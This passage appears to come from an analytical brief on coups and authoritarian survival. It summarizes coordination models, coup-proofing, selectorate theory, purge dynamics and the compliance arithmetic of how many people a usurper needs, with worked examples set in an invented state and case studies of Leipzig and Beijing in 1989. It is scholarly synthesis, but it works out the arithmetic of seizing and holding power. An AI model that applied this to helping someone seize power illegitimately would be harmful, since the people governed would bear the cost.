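The model has only two choices, joining and staying out, and it counts everyone who stays out in the regime's favor, even a general whose inaction is all the plotters need. The model fits better if "joining" means refusing to defend the government. Then θ is the share of armed people who must refuse, and k is the punishment for refusing if the government survives.

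The simple formula also depends on very precise signals. With noisier signals, people rely more on their prior beliefs about the regime. Suppose b = 1, k = 1, and signal errors are as large as the usual variation in regime strength (a standard deviation of 1 for both). If people initially expected θ to be 0.8 on average, the full equation gives a threshold of about 0.31 instead of 0.5. A regime with a true θ of 0.4, which would fall under the simple formula, then survives because people expected it to be strong. If they initially expected θ to be 0.2 on average, the threshold rises to about 0.69.

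### Estimates from past coups

Baker and colleagues fit the model to Cline Center data on about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. Coup attempts occurred in 839 of 10,764 country-years and succeeded in 376 of them. They infer the benefit, b, from whether a coup was attempted and the regime's strength, θ, from whether the attempt succeeded, because neither can be observed directly.

The estimated benefit of a coup is lower in richer, faster-growing and more democratic countries and under older regimes. It is higher where there are more protests. The estimates of regime strength are much less precise, probably because only years with a coup attempt provide evidence about it.

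The paper then changes one characteristic at a time, by one standard deviation, and recalculates the history of 5,076 country-years with enough data.

| Change | Years with a coup attempt | Failed | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (observed) | 398 | 225 | 173 |
| More democracy | 370 | 207 | 163 |
| More coup-proofing | 398 | 198 | 200 |
| More reliable information | 398 | 225 | 173 |

More democracy reduces attempts by about 7 percent. Better information hardly changes the number of successes, but the number of coups that attract wide participation and still fail drops from three to about one.

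Part of this pattern comes from the model's assumptions. A coup attempt occurs in the model whenever b is positive, regardless of the regime's strength, so changes in coup-proofing or information could not have changed the figure of 398. Baker and colleagues present these exercises as thought experiments rather than definitive results.

The lack of head counts is a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues write that the share of potential participants who took part is "rarely available". They therefore assume that less than 10 percent took part in coups labelled conspiratorial, which they treat as weak, and more than 90 percent in coups labelled popular, which they treat as strong. All 198 weak coups failed, while 71 of the 82 strong ones succeeded. Of the 559 that were neither, 305 (55 percent) succeeded.

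The labels are rough, which weakens this as evidence that participation decides the outcome. If the weak coups are the events that the Cline Center lists as conspiracies, they never became open attempts and so failed by definition. A popular coup is one with broad support, which may be a poor guide to what share of the army joined. Most coups fall into the middle group, where the model's only measure of size is a range from 10 to 90 percent.

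The estimated errors in people's signals are large, between about 1 and 1.75 times the usual variation in regime strength. An officer with a signal that poor could easily mistake a hopeless attempt for a promising one. The formula b / (1 + b) is therefore much more useful for showing how a small change in incentives can change which side an army takes than for predicting a particular coup.

Laboratory evidence gives another reason for caution. Baker and colleagues cite Heinemann (2024), who found only limited support for how such models predict which outcome players will settle on. They also cite experiments by Helland and colleagues (2021), in which people's choices often fitted a simpler theory better. In that theory, players reason only a few steps about what others will do, whereas in the model they follow the chain of expectations to its end. Officers with a few hours to decide may well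 reason only a few steps too, in which case the first reports they hear could matter more than the model implies.

### Weight and numbers

Capozza's *When Coups Win* (2026) also models coordination, but within an elite. It weights each person by arms, command and proximity. People without these add nothing, so even a large mob does not amount to a small coup. A regiment on a distant border has arms but no proximity, and the coup may be decided before it can arrive.

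This seems to contradict a model in which the outcome depends on the share of people who join. The conflict is smaller if θ is a share of weight rather than of people. Suppose that ten commanders near the capital of the invented state share all the weight equally, and that each has 500 soldiers. If θ is 0.4, the plotters need four commanders, who bring 2,000 soldiers, or about 3 percent of the 60,000, as long as the other 58,000 stay where they are.

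Baker and colleagues' model only partly fits a small group of commanders, because it assumes that no single person can change the result. Each player therefore takes the outcome as given and guesses what it will be. In a group of ten, one commander can affect the result by raising the number of supporters from three to four. The plotters can approach him personally, and he can bargain over his choice. They have fewer people to persuade, but a single refusal can defeat them.

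Unarmed numbers probably also matter in some cases. The people around the White House in 1991 had neither arms nor command, but they were in the right place, and Yazov stopped when he heard how many there were. But they were resisting a seizure, while Capozza's claim is about people who join one. A crowd might be no help in seizing a ministry and still make soldiers unwilling to seize it.

Capozza's second argument concerns the success rate. Plotters can choose when to move, and they do so as soon as their chances justify the risk. Suppose they gain G if they succeed and lose L if they fail. They break even when their chance of success is L / (G + L), the same calculation the indifferent player makes in the other model. If G and L are equal, the chance is one-half. If they would lose three times as much by failing as they would gain by succeeding, they wait until they have a 75 percent chance.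 Ministers and service chiefs already have a good deal to lose, so this could explain why coups they lead succeed about three-quarters of the time.

On this view, the success rate of about half reflects the plotters' risks and rewards, so it can't be used to judge the strength of the regimes they attack. This holds only if plotters judge their chances well. If they were usually too optimistic, the success rate would be below their break-even point. Nobody has measured the gain from success (G) and the loss from failure (L) across many coups, so the rate could have other causes.

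The two models differ most clearly on what happens when regimes become stronger. In Capozza's model, plotters wait longer, so there are fewer attempts but the success rate stays the same. In Baker and colleagues' model, there are as many attempts as before, but fewer succeed. In recent decades, attempts have become rarer while the success rate has remained fairly stable. That fits Capozza's model, but Baker and colleagues' model produces nearly the same pattern when the benefits of a coup fall, so the trend doesn't show which model is right.

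Capozza also argues that people who are waiting to see who wins have a reason to move early, because the winners purge the losers. In the model with b and k, anyone who stays out gets 0 whatever happens. If anyone who stays out of a successful coup instead loses c, the advantage of having joined is b + c, so fear of a purge has the same effect as a larger reward. The threshold becomes (b + c) / (b + c + k). With b = 0.5, c = 0.5 and k = 1, it rises from 0.33 to 0.5, which is enough to bring down the regime with θ = 0.4. But Capozza argues that a reputation for savagery helps only up to a point, because purges also hurt those who carry them out and few people want to join a junta that they fear too much.

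### Dividing the armed forces

Rulers can raise the number of people who must give way. Quinlivan defines coup-proofing as the actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup. In Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, these included filling critical posts with relatives or members of trusted groups, creating security agencies that watch the army and one another, and building a second army outside the regular chain of command. Political scientists call the use of rival forces counterbalancing.

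According to Quinlivan, the second army has to be large enough, loyal enough, and close enough to the centers of the regime to engage disloyal troops there. It doesn't have to match the first army or be able to win a civil war. In 1998, the size of the second army relative to the first varied widely among the three countries.

| Country | Regular ground forces | Main parallel forces |
|---|---|---|
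| Saudi Arabia | 9 brigades | 8 brigades |
| Iraq | 18 divisions | 6 divisions and 6 brigades |
| Syria | 9 divisions | 2 divisions |

Location partly made up for the guard forces' smaller size. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army near its borders and placed National Guard garrisons between the army and the capital. Iraq's Republican Guard was only about one large brigade when the war with Iran began in 1980. When it went to the front, the regime sent one unit back to protect the capital.

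Loyalty limits how large such a force can be. Quinlivan calculates that a community with Iraq's age structure needs more than 70,000 members to supply 10,000 men aged 20 to 39, even if every man that age serves. Saddam Hussein's tribe was about 0.1 percent of Iraq's population. In the invented state of 10 million people, a tribe with the same share of the population would have 10,000 members. It could supply about 1,400 men aged 20 to 39, so a ruler who wanted a larger guard would have to trust people outside the tribe.

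Quinlivan's main evidence that coup-proofing works is that these regimes survived. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, and then Hafez al-Asad stayed in power for decades. But three long-lived regimes can't show how often the same measures fail elsewhere. Erica De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) examined that question more broadly and found that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed. It does so mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it harder for the different forces to coordinate.

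A pure coordination account does not easily explain this finding. If officers cared only about joining the winner, a separate guard would matter mainly by making it harder for plotters to convince everyone at once. De Bruin's result suggests that some armed people have a stake in the government and will fight for it even when the outcome is uncertain. In the model, such people have a very low or negative b, and the plotters must either win without them or defeat them.

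Counterbalancing carries risks for the ruler. De Bruin found no reduction in coup attempts, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), about her later book, attributes the increase to resentment within the regular military. Rival forces also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. A reviewer of the book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, had separately concluded that counterbalancing does little to prevent coups.

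Baker and colleagues, unlike De Bruin, estimate that coup-proofing increases successful coups, because their model associates more coup-proofing with weaker regimes. They suggest that governments may adopt coup-proofing because they are already in danger. If so, the counterfactual estimates don't show what would happen if a ruler created a new guard. The average coup-proofing score also differs very little between years with a successful coup (1.72) and years with a failed one (1.67), given a standard deviation of about 0.65.

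A presidential guard has the narrower job of preventing the leader's capture. This could affect coordination as well as the leader's safety, because a leader who is still free can tell the army that the coup has not yet won. Coup handbooks treat capturing the leader as a key objective, but Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, points out that researchers had not tested whether it makes a coup more likely to succeed, and knew little about how leaders avoid capture.

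Suppose that the ruler of the invented state moves 2,000 of the 60,000 soldiers and police into a loyal guard around the palace. The country has no more armed people than before, but the 500 plotters and followers now face a force four times their size that has a reason to resist. Even without such a guard, the 500 can take the state only if almost everyone who could reach them in time stands aside or joins. If 1 percent of the 59,500 armed bystanders were close enough to intervene and chose to fight, those 595 people would outnumber the plotters and their followers.

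## How many supporters a ruler needs to stay in power

After a usurper seizes power, the people most likely to remove him are those closest to him. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) covers the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds of them lost power by unconstitutional means. Regime insiders overthrew more than two-thirds of those, or roughly 45 percent of all the dictators in the data.

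### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory is the best-known attempt to say how many supporters a ruler has to satisfy. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out most fully in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Its two main quantities are W, the number of supporters a ruler must keep, and S, the size of the selectorate they come from.

The theory assumes that rulers want above all to stay in office, and then to keep as much of the state's revenue as they can for their own purposes. They win support by providing private and public goods. Private goods, such as cash, import licenses and well-paid posts, go only to members of the winning coalition. Public goods, such as clean water or a free press, benefit everybody.

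The size of a ruler's coalition determines whether private or public goods buy more support for the same money. Suppose that a ruler has 100 million to spend and could use it to build hospitals worth 50 to each resident. If he has 200 supporters, he could give each of them 500,000 in cash, which they would prefer to the hospitals. If he has 5 million supporters, the cash comes to only 20 each, so they would prefer the hospitals. The theory therefore predicts that rulers with small coalitions hand out private goods and rulers with large ones provide more public goods.

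In a democracy, the rules often determine W, the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power. *The Logic of Political Survival* gives the example of a two-party parliament elected by districts. A prime minister needs half of the seats, and winning each seat takes half of the votes in its district, so the support of a quarter of the voters is enough. In a country with 6 million voters, W would be 1.5 million. Dictatorships seldom have rules from which W can be calculated.

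### The price of loyalty

In the invented state, the ruler depends on 200 supporters from a selectorate of 10,000. Suppose he has 100 million a year to share out and gives it all to them, so that each receives 500,000. A rival then asks one of the supporters to defect. The rival will also need a coalition of 200, but he can choose its members from the whole selectorate. If he chooses at random, the defector's chance of a place is W/S, or 2 percent, and his expected income is

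(W/S) × 500,000 = 0.02 × 500,000 = 10,000.

The supporter would give up 500,000 for an expected 10,000, so he stays. The ruler could cut his supporters' pay to just over 10,000 each, which would take about 2 million in total and leave him 98 million.

A low W/S makes supporters loyal because they are easy to replace. If the selectorate had only 400 members, a defector would have an even chance of a place in the next coalition, so defecting would be worth 250,000 on average. The ruler would have to pay each of the 200 supporters more than that, or over 50 million in total. A ruler therefore does best with a small coalition and a large selectorate, such as a party with many members but very few who matter.

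This simple case understates the rival's strength. He can promise the supporters he needs the entire revenue for the first year, but his promises about later years are less credible. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, explain that once a new ruler is secure, he reshuffles his coalition and replaces the people he distrusts. His supporters know this beforehand, so they discount what he promises them for later years. An established ruler has already reshuffled his coalition, so his remaining supporters can expect to be paid for as long as he stays in power.

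The full theory compares these two streams of income. In a simplified version with private goods only, R is the yearly revenue, x is what the ruler pays each supporter per year, and δ is the value today of a payment of 1 next year. A supporter who stays receives x every year. A defector receives R/W in the first year, and after that he has a W/S chance of receiving x every year. The supporter stays if

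x / (1 − δ) ≥ R/W + [δ / (1 − δ)] × (W/S) × x,

and so the least the ruler can pay is

x = (1 − δ)(R/W) / (1 − δW/S).

With δ = 0.9, this comes to 50,000/0.982, or about 50,900. That is five times the amount in the simple case but about a tenth of the rival's first offer. The ruler spends 10.2 million a year on his 200 supporters and keeps 89.8 million.

The table shows how the result changes with the size of the coalition when S stays at 10,000.

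| Winning coalition (W) | Least pay per supporter | Total cost | Ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50,900 | 10.2 million | 89.8 million |
| 2,000 | 6,100 | 12.2 million | 87.8 million |
| 5,000 | 3,600 | 18.2 million | 81.8 million |
| 8,000 | 4,500 | 35.7 million | 64.3 million |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million | 0 |

The ruler always loses when the coalition grows. His supporters lose at first because more people share the money, but past a certain size they gain because they become hard to replace and the ruler has to spend more on them. In this version, each supporter's pay is lowest when the coalition has about 5,600 members. The full theory also includes public goods, which make large coalitions more attractive, so the size at which supporters are worst off is smaller.

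Loyalty also depends on how long supporters expect the ruler to last. Suppose everyone learns that he will die within the year. A loyal supporter then gets one more payment, and after that, like a defector, he cannot be sure that the successor will pay him. The ruler has to match the rival's first offer of 500,000, so his 200 supporters now cost him the whole 100 million. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expect rulers to hide serious illness. They attribute the fall of Robert Mugabe, who ruled Zimbabwe for 37 years, to his failing health and fears that his wife would succeed him. The army and the elite had stayed loyal while the economy collapsed.

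Before the seizure, a usurper is in the rival's position. Any officer he approaches has to consider whether the usurper will still want him a year later. The usurper can offer a great deal for the night of the seizure but has trouble making believable promises about later years, so the theory implies that he has to pay more for support than the established ruler. The calculation leaves out fear and conviction, which may reduce what either has to pay.

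### Measuring the winning coalition

Nobody has a list of each dictator's essential supporters, so researchers estimate W from a country's institutions. The index in *The Logic of Political Survival* gives a country one point for each of four conditions:

- The regime is not military.
- The chief executive does not take office by heredity or through a rigged or unopposed election.
- Recruitment to the top post is relatively open.
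- The country has a competitive party system.

Dividing the total by four gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The book's index of S has three values, 0, 0.5 and 1, and is based on how the country selects its legislature.

These scores do not measure shares of the population. A civilian regime that meets none of the other three conditions scores 0.25 whether its ruler depends on 20 people or 20,000. The invented ruler's 200 supporters make up 0.002 percent of his country's population. *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid* (Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug, 2016) also found that W was larger than S in 1,513 of the book's 12,459 observations, which is impossible because the winning coalition is by definition part of the selectorate. In other cases S is zero, so W/S is undefined, and the book had to adjust the ratio to get a value.

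In 2022, two of the people who developed the theory replaced the five-step index with a finer one, based on data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), whose expert surveys cover almost every country since 1789. The new index has four components: the independence of the body that runs elections, the autonomy of opposition parties, how hard it is to form a party or take part in one, and whether succession is closed, meaning that it runs through a family, the military or a single party.

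Each component is first put on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The average of the four, w, is then stretched to run from 0 to 1:

W = (w − lowest w) / (highest w − lowest w).

The result is a scale with thousands of distinct values. A score of 0.5 means a country lies halfway between the most closed and the most open cases in the data. It doesn't mean the ruler needs support from half the population or half the selectorate. Banning an opposition party lowers the score even if the ruler depends on exactly the same generals as before.

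### The dispute over the evidence

*Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) challenged the statistics behind selectorate theory. Countries with a high W, where a ruler needs many supporters, are mostly democracies, and the correlation between W and democracy is about 0.8. Researchers who want to credit W with better schools or longer lives therefore have to separate its effect from that of democracy in general.

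The 2003 book tried to do this in two steps. It first used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then controlled only for the part of the score they left unexplained. By construction, that part is unrelated to W, so whatever W and democracy have in common counts as an effect of W. Clarke and Stone prove that the estimated effect of W is then the same as if the analysis had left democracy out.

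The book's result for national savings shows how much this can matter. It estimated that savings rise by 12.64 when W goes from 0 to 1. The book had treated democracy and national income in the same way, and each distorted the estimate. Democracy contributed 1.01 × (−7.74), or −7.82, and income contributed 3.69 × 6.24, or 23.04. The total bias is 15.22, and the corrected estimate is

12.64 − 15.22 = −2.58,

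which is not statistically different from zero.

When Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 such results, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 became significant in the opposite direction. The method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years to life expectancy was too high by a factor of more than four. Coalition size (W) and its ratio to the selectorate (W/S) also had a correlation of 0.99 in the book's data, so those tests could hardly show whether the ratio, which explains loyalty in the theory, matters separately from coalition size.

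Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of their method but rejected the conclusion. Their new tests controlled only for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. W had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of the 31 it explained more of the variation than the other elements did.

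The two sides disagree about what to hold constant. The original W index shares some components with the standard democracy score, so controlling for the whole score also removes part of W, which counts in favor of the retest. But competitive parties and open recruitment to the top post are much of what people mean by democracy. The retest may therefore show that these features improve public services, without showing that they do so by changing the number of supporters a leader needs.

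Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, raised an objection that matters more for a usurper. They doubt that the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts in regimes where formal institutions for changing the ruler are absent or have no effect. For example, a party congress may look like the selectorate because the constitution lets it choose the leader, while three generals actually decide. They also consider the measurements of W and S flawed, including those behind the book's claims about how long rulers survive, and find the book's assumptions more restrictive than those of earlier work on selectorates.

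The V-Dem index partly addresses the complaint about measurement. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022) compared it with eight common measures of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The new index generally did better, even among non-democracies, which suggests that it captures something about dictatorships. This doesn't settle the first objection, because an index can predict policy well without identifying the people a dictator depends on.

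Bormann and colleagues proposed an alternative that does use shares of the population. Their selectorate (S) is everyone outside the ethnic groups that suffer political discrimination, and their winning coalition (W) is all the ethnic groups with representatives in the government. If groups making up 30 percent of the invented state hold government posts, and the state discriminates against another 10 percent, then W is 0.3, S is 0.9 and W/S is one-third. W can never exceed S on this measure. Bormann and colleagues tested it on the theory's claim that regimes with smaller coalitions receive more foreign aid, and concluded that it was a valid alternative.

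By this count, the ruler of the invented state has a winning coalition of 3 million people instead of 200. Nearly all of them are farmers, shopkeepers and children who could not remove him. The measure may be a good guide to which groups receive roads and jobs, and it fits countries where politics is organized by ethnicity. But it can't show how many members of a favored group the ruler has to keep happy.

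### Coalition size and the risk of a coup

The table of payments suggests that supporters are most likely to turn on a ruler when the coalition is mid-sized, because that is when they get the least. Members of a very small coalition are well paid and easy to replace, and members of a very large one benefit from high spending and public goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that members of a mid-sized coalition could gain if it either shrank or grew. A purge would leave more for the survivors, while liberalization would force the ruler to spend more on everyone.

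*Coups* (2025), an extension of selectorate theory, names three structural conditions that make a coup likely. One is that the ruler's coalition is close to the size at which its members are worst off, which is small or intermediate. A ruler with 200 supporters may be safer than one with several thousand, but the theory cannot give the dangerous size as a number of people. Researchers would need to know how much people in a given country value public goods, and the available indices measure coalition size on a scale rather than as a headcount.

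The size of the coalition also changes in response to danger. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated each ruler's risk of a coup and of a revolution from the ruler's health and time in office, the economy and the existing institutions. They then examined how the coalition's size changed over the next few years. Rulers tended to shrink the coalition when a coup was the greater threat and to enlarge it when a revolution was. The estimated risks predicted these changes at least as well as actual coups and revolutions did, which suggests that rulers often act before either occurs.

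This finding needs careful interpretation because it again measures W with the V-Dem index. When the index falls, the ruler has usually restricted parties or elections, or closed off the succession. The index does not record whether he has also purged his inner circle.

*Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) reports on a more direct measure, which covers 1789 to 2020. Country experts identified each regime's support groups. A group qualifies if it supports the regime and if withdrawing its support would substantially increase the chance that the regime loses power. This is close to the test for a cooperator, but it applies to social groups rather than individuals, and it includes groups with no direct part in making policy.

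Regimes with larger support coalitions lasted longer because they were less likely to fall to popular uprisings. A larger coalition did not clearly reduce the risk that a regime would end in a military coup or a self-coup. This fits poorly with the warning in the brief's summary that narrow coalitions are more vulnerable to coups. A plausible explanation is that adding a million farmers to a regime's supporters makes a revolt less likely but does little to stop a few colonels in the capital from seizing power.

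The variety of supporters mattered too. An otherwise average regime backed by one social group had about a 10 percent chance of breaking down in the following year. For a regime backed by ten or more groups, the chance was below 4 percent. If these rates stayed constant, the first regime would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years, and the second at least 66 percent.

These results can be reconciled with selectorate theory, in which a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate keeps the ruler safe. Kiflemariam and Knutsen describe the survival of regimes, and a regime can outlast many rulers. A broad ruling party might govern for half a century while replacing its leader every few years, whereas a dictator with 200 supporters might hold office for thirty years and leave behind a regime that collapses when he dies. A usurper who only wants to rule for his own lifetime therefore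 has less reason to want a broad coalition than one who hopes to found a lasting regime.

### Coalitions that purge themselves

Selectorate theory mostly treats W, the number of supporters a ruler needs, as given by a country's institutions. In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked which ruling groups can survive when only their members' self-interest holds them together. In their model, each member has some amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half of the group's total power can permanently remove the rest. Members want first to stay in the group, and then to have as large a share of power as possible. No member can make a binding promise to stop purging.

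A group is stable if no subgroup is both strong enough to remove the other members and stable itself. The subgroup's own stability matters because anyone who joins a purge has to consider whether he will be purged next.

Suppose all members have almost the same power, with differences just large enough to break ties. A group of one is stable, but a group of two is not, because the slightly stronger member removes the other. In a group of three, any two could remove the third, but the stronger of those two would then remove the weaker. The weaker one can foresee this, so he refuses to take part, and the group of three survives.

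A group of four is unstable because three members can safely remove the fourth. In a group of five, three members form a majority and would be stable on their own, so they remove the other two. If four of the five removed only one person, the remaining group of four would be unstable and would soon lose another member. In the model, the three weakest members survive, because each has a larger share of power alongside weak partners than alongside strong ones.

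A group of six shrinks to three in the same way. Seven is stable, because any majority of seven has four, five or six members, and none of those sizes is stable. The next stable size is 15. In general, the stable sizes are

1, 3, 7, 15, 31, ... or 2^m − 1 for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The exact numbers depend on how ties are resolved. If members had equal power and an even split protected both sides, the stable sizes would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In both versions, each stable size is about twice the one before.

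A coalition that starts to shrink may therefore end up smaller than the ruler wants. If one member of an inner circle of seven dies or becomes unnecessary, perhaps because automated systems have taken over his work, the remaining six are unstable, and the model predicts that they will shrink to three. Because losing one member leads to the removal of three more, members of a stable coalition have a reason to defend a colleague they dislike. The usurper also has a reason for caution, because in the model he is just one of the seven and may be among those removed.

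Unequal power changes the result. If four men have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the strongest has 10 out of 22, just under half. The other three have 12 between them, enough to remove him. None of them would side with him, because he could then remove his partners. The three would stay together after he fell, because if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the two would soon remove the other. If the strongest man's power were 13, he would have more than the other three combined and could rule alone. A small increase in a ruler's own power can therefore reduce the number of partners he needs from several to none, but a ruler just short of that point may be in more danger than his weaker colleagues.

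The model is very abstract. Real members are rarely sure how much power each of them has, and friendship, ideology or a shared crime may hold a group together at a size that is unstable in the model. Purged officials sometimes come back. The predictions also look least convincing for large groups. If the invented ruler's 200 supporters all had about the same power, they would shrink to 127 under the model, but it is hard to believe that 200 people could foresee such a long chain of purges. The reasoning is more plausible for a junta of five or seven. It also includes a danger that the calculation of payments leaves out, since the survivors of a purge get more money but may be less safe.

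### Powerful supporters who leave resistance to others

Supporters who can remove a ruler may still fail to stop him from making himself independent of them. *Strong elites, weak resistance* (2026) argues that stopping him becomes harder as the number of powerful insiders grows. Every insider benefits if someone restrains the dictator, but whoever confronts him risks prison or death. Each is therefore tempted to leave it to someone else, which an insider cannot do if he is the only person able to stop the dictator.

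A standard game called the volunteer's dilemma shows how a larger group can be less likely to stop a power grab. Suppose that any one general can stop it by speaking up, and that the benefit to each general of stopping it is four times the harm he suffers by speaking up. If there is only one general, he will act. With two who can't coordinate, each acts with a probability of 75 percent in equilibrium, and the chance that neither does is about 6 percent. With ten, each acts with a probability of only 14 percent, and the chance that nobody does rises to 21 percent, even though the ten have more power in total than the two. If stopping the power grab takes several generals at once, they also have to coordinate, just as coup plotters do.

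The article tests its argument on dictatorships since 1946. It measures resistance by coup attempts in which insiders try to replace the leader but keep the regime. The military attempted fewer of these coups where the ruling party was stronger, and party elites attempted fewer where the military was stronger. In one comparison, a military coup is more likely than not when the party has little or no power, but its probability is almost zero when the party is strong.

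A further test of the argument uses armored vehicles to measure how mechanized an army is. Heavily mechanized armies find it harder to carry out a coup, so party elites have less reason to wait for the generals. As the argument predicts, a one-standard-deviation increase in mechanization was associated with a 12 percent higher likelihood of a coup attempt by party elites.

This evidence is indirect, because the argument is about the number of powerful people but the main test compares the strength of two institutions. Elites may also have been content in a year without a coup attempt, and the statistical model can only partly rule this out. The article treats its findings as preliminary and acknowledges that rivalry could produce the same pattern. Generals may hold back because they fear that the party will side with the dictator, rather than because they hope it will act for them. *Can't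 coalesce, can't constrain* (Kaire, 2024) develops the idea that conflicting interests may keep elites who look powerful from agreeing on when or how to challenge a dictator.

On either explanation, W measures how many people's support a ruler has to keep, but it is a poor measure of how well they can restrain him. The 200 supporters in the invented state could bring down their ruler if enough of them left together. But if he removes them one at a time, each may wait for another to object.

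## How the number of people needed affects the chance of failure

Because each person a usurper needs can refuse to help, needing more people makes a seizure of power less likely to succeed under some conditions, but this reasoning is badly wrong under others.

### The arithmetic of compliance

Suppose that a plan needs n people, that every one of them is essential, and that each complies with probability p whatever the others do. The plan then succeeds with probability

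p^n.

If each person independently complies with a probability of 95 percent, a plan that needs 10 people has a 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, chance of success. Failure becomes more likely than success once the plan needs 14 people. With 500 people, the chance of success is about seven in a trillion. To raise that to 60 percent, each person's probability of complying would have to be about 99.9 percent.

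Large seizures can succeed, which would never happen if real seizures worked this way. The Turkish commanders of 1980 used an entire army, and coups led by top officers, who can give orders to the most people, succeed more often than coups led by sergeants.

The assumption that everyone is essential is the easiest to give up. Suppose 450 of the 500 people are enough. If p is 0.95, about 475 will comply on average, and fewer than 450 will comply only about twice in a million attempts. A large group has an advantage here over a small one that needs the same share of its members. A plan that needs 9 people out of 10 succeeds 91 percent of the time, while one that needs 450 out of 500 is nearly certain to succeed, because a few chance refusals matter less in a large group.

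But people in a coup seldom decide independently. As in the coordination model, they watch one another and react to the same news. Suppose a single event, such as a broadcast by the president the plotters failed to catch, lowers everyone's p from 0.95 to 0.85. On average, about 425 of the 500 will then comply, and the plan will get the 450 it needs in fewer than one in a thousand attempts.

If such an event has a 30 percent chance of occurring, the plan succeeds about 70 percent of the time. A force of 50,000 with the same margin would do no better. The average person in this example has a 92 percent chance of complying. If 500 people complied independently at that rate, the plan would succeed about 95 percent of the time. The usurper's chance of success is therefore 25 percentage points lower purely because people change their minds together.

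Shared decisions can also help a usurper who needs everyone to comply. If ten essential people all follow the same lead, so that either all of them comply or none does, the chance of success is 95 percent, compared with 60 percent if they decide separately. Machines running the same software might also act together in this way. A usurper who can spare some people does better if they decide separately.

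The simple formula also leaves out replacements. If the usurper can replace someone who refuses with probability r before it is too late, each post is filled with probability p + (1 − p)r. With p = 0.95 and r = 0.9, this comes to 0.995, and a plan with ten essential posts succeeds 95 percent of the time.

A more realistic plan needs a few people whom nobody can replace in time and most, but not all, of a larger pool. Suppose it needs three irreplaceable people and any 450 of another 500. The pool almost never falls short, so the chance of success is about 0.95^3, or 86 percent. Adding a thousand soldiers to the pool barely changes that chance, but adding seven more irreplaceable people lowers it to 60 percent.

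The need for secrecy is a second reason for plotters to keep their numbers low, and p^n fits it better than the first, since one informer may be enough to end a plot. If each member of the plotting core has a 1 percent chance of giving the plan away in any month, ten people have a 55 percent chance of keeping it secret for six months, and twenty people have a 30 percent chance. People who cooperate without knowing about the plot do not add to this risk.

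### Leipzig, October 1989

In Leipzig and Beijing in 1989, regimes ordered armed men to act against crowds. Both cases show what happens when enforcement staff hold back, though neither was a coup.

The East German leader, Erich Honecker, had ordered his officials to prevent any further unrest. Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* describes the preparations for the demonstration in Leipzig on 9 October. The authorities assembled about 8,000 men from the police, the secret police, the army and the factory militias, and sent another 5,000 party members and officials to argue with the crowd. Police commanders had expected up to 50,000 demonstrators. More than 70,000 came, or about nine for each armed man.

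At 18:35 the police chief, Major General Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister's permission to protect his men instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in the district, then ordered the forces to take no action unless attacked. He had asked Egon Krenz, the Politburo member in charge of security, whether to break up the march at the main station. By the time Krenz called back, the march had passed the station.

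Accounts differ on how much Berlin had to do with the decision. According to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *October 9, 1989*, a museum's account, Hackenberg withdrew the order on his own because he couldn't reach Honecker by telephone. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Krenz's supporters credited him with preventing violence, though others disputed this. In all these versions, a handful of senior men made the decision. Most of the 8,000 did not have to refuse anything. They protected the demonstrators by obeying an order to hold back, but they might also have obeyed an order to attack.

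The factory militias were the exception. Hertle reports that five of their companies turned out at 40 to 58 percent of full strength, because about half of the men had stayed at home or changed sides. A plan that needed 90 percent of the men would have failed before the march began. Hertle thinks the commanders lost the will to act because the crowd was unexpectedly large, which would make the crowd's size a shared event of the kind in the calculation. The crowd's size can't explain the missing militiamen, who had decided earlier. The party removed Honecker nine days after the march, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

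### Beijing, May and June 1989

Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite force based near Beijing. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a transcript of his court-martial, records that on 18 May 1989 his superiors told him to send 15,000 men and 200 to 300 armored vehicles into the capital to enforce martial law. Xu objected that soldiers could not tell good people from bad ones in a crowd, and said he was unwilling to take part. But he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar. At his trial he said he thought the unit should carry out the order and that only he personally did not want to take part.

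Xu may not have held out for long. According to *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026), other officers persuaded him the next day to lead the troops after all, and he began giving instructions for the move. The leadership had decided the night before to remove him. Xu had reason to play down his defiance in court, and the prosecutors had reason to exaggerate it, but nobody disputes that the 38th Group Army went to Beijing without him.

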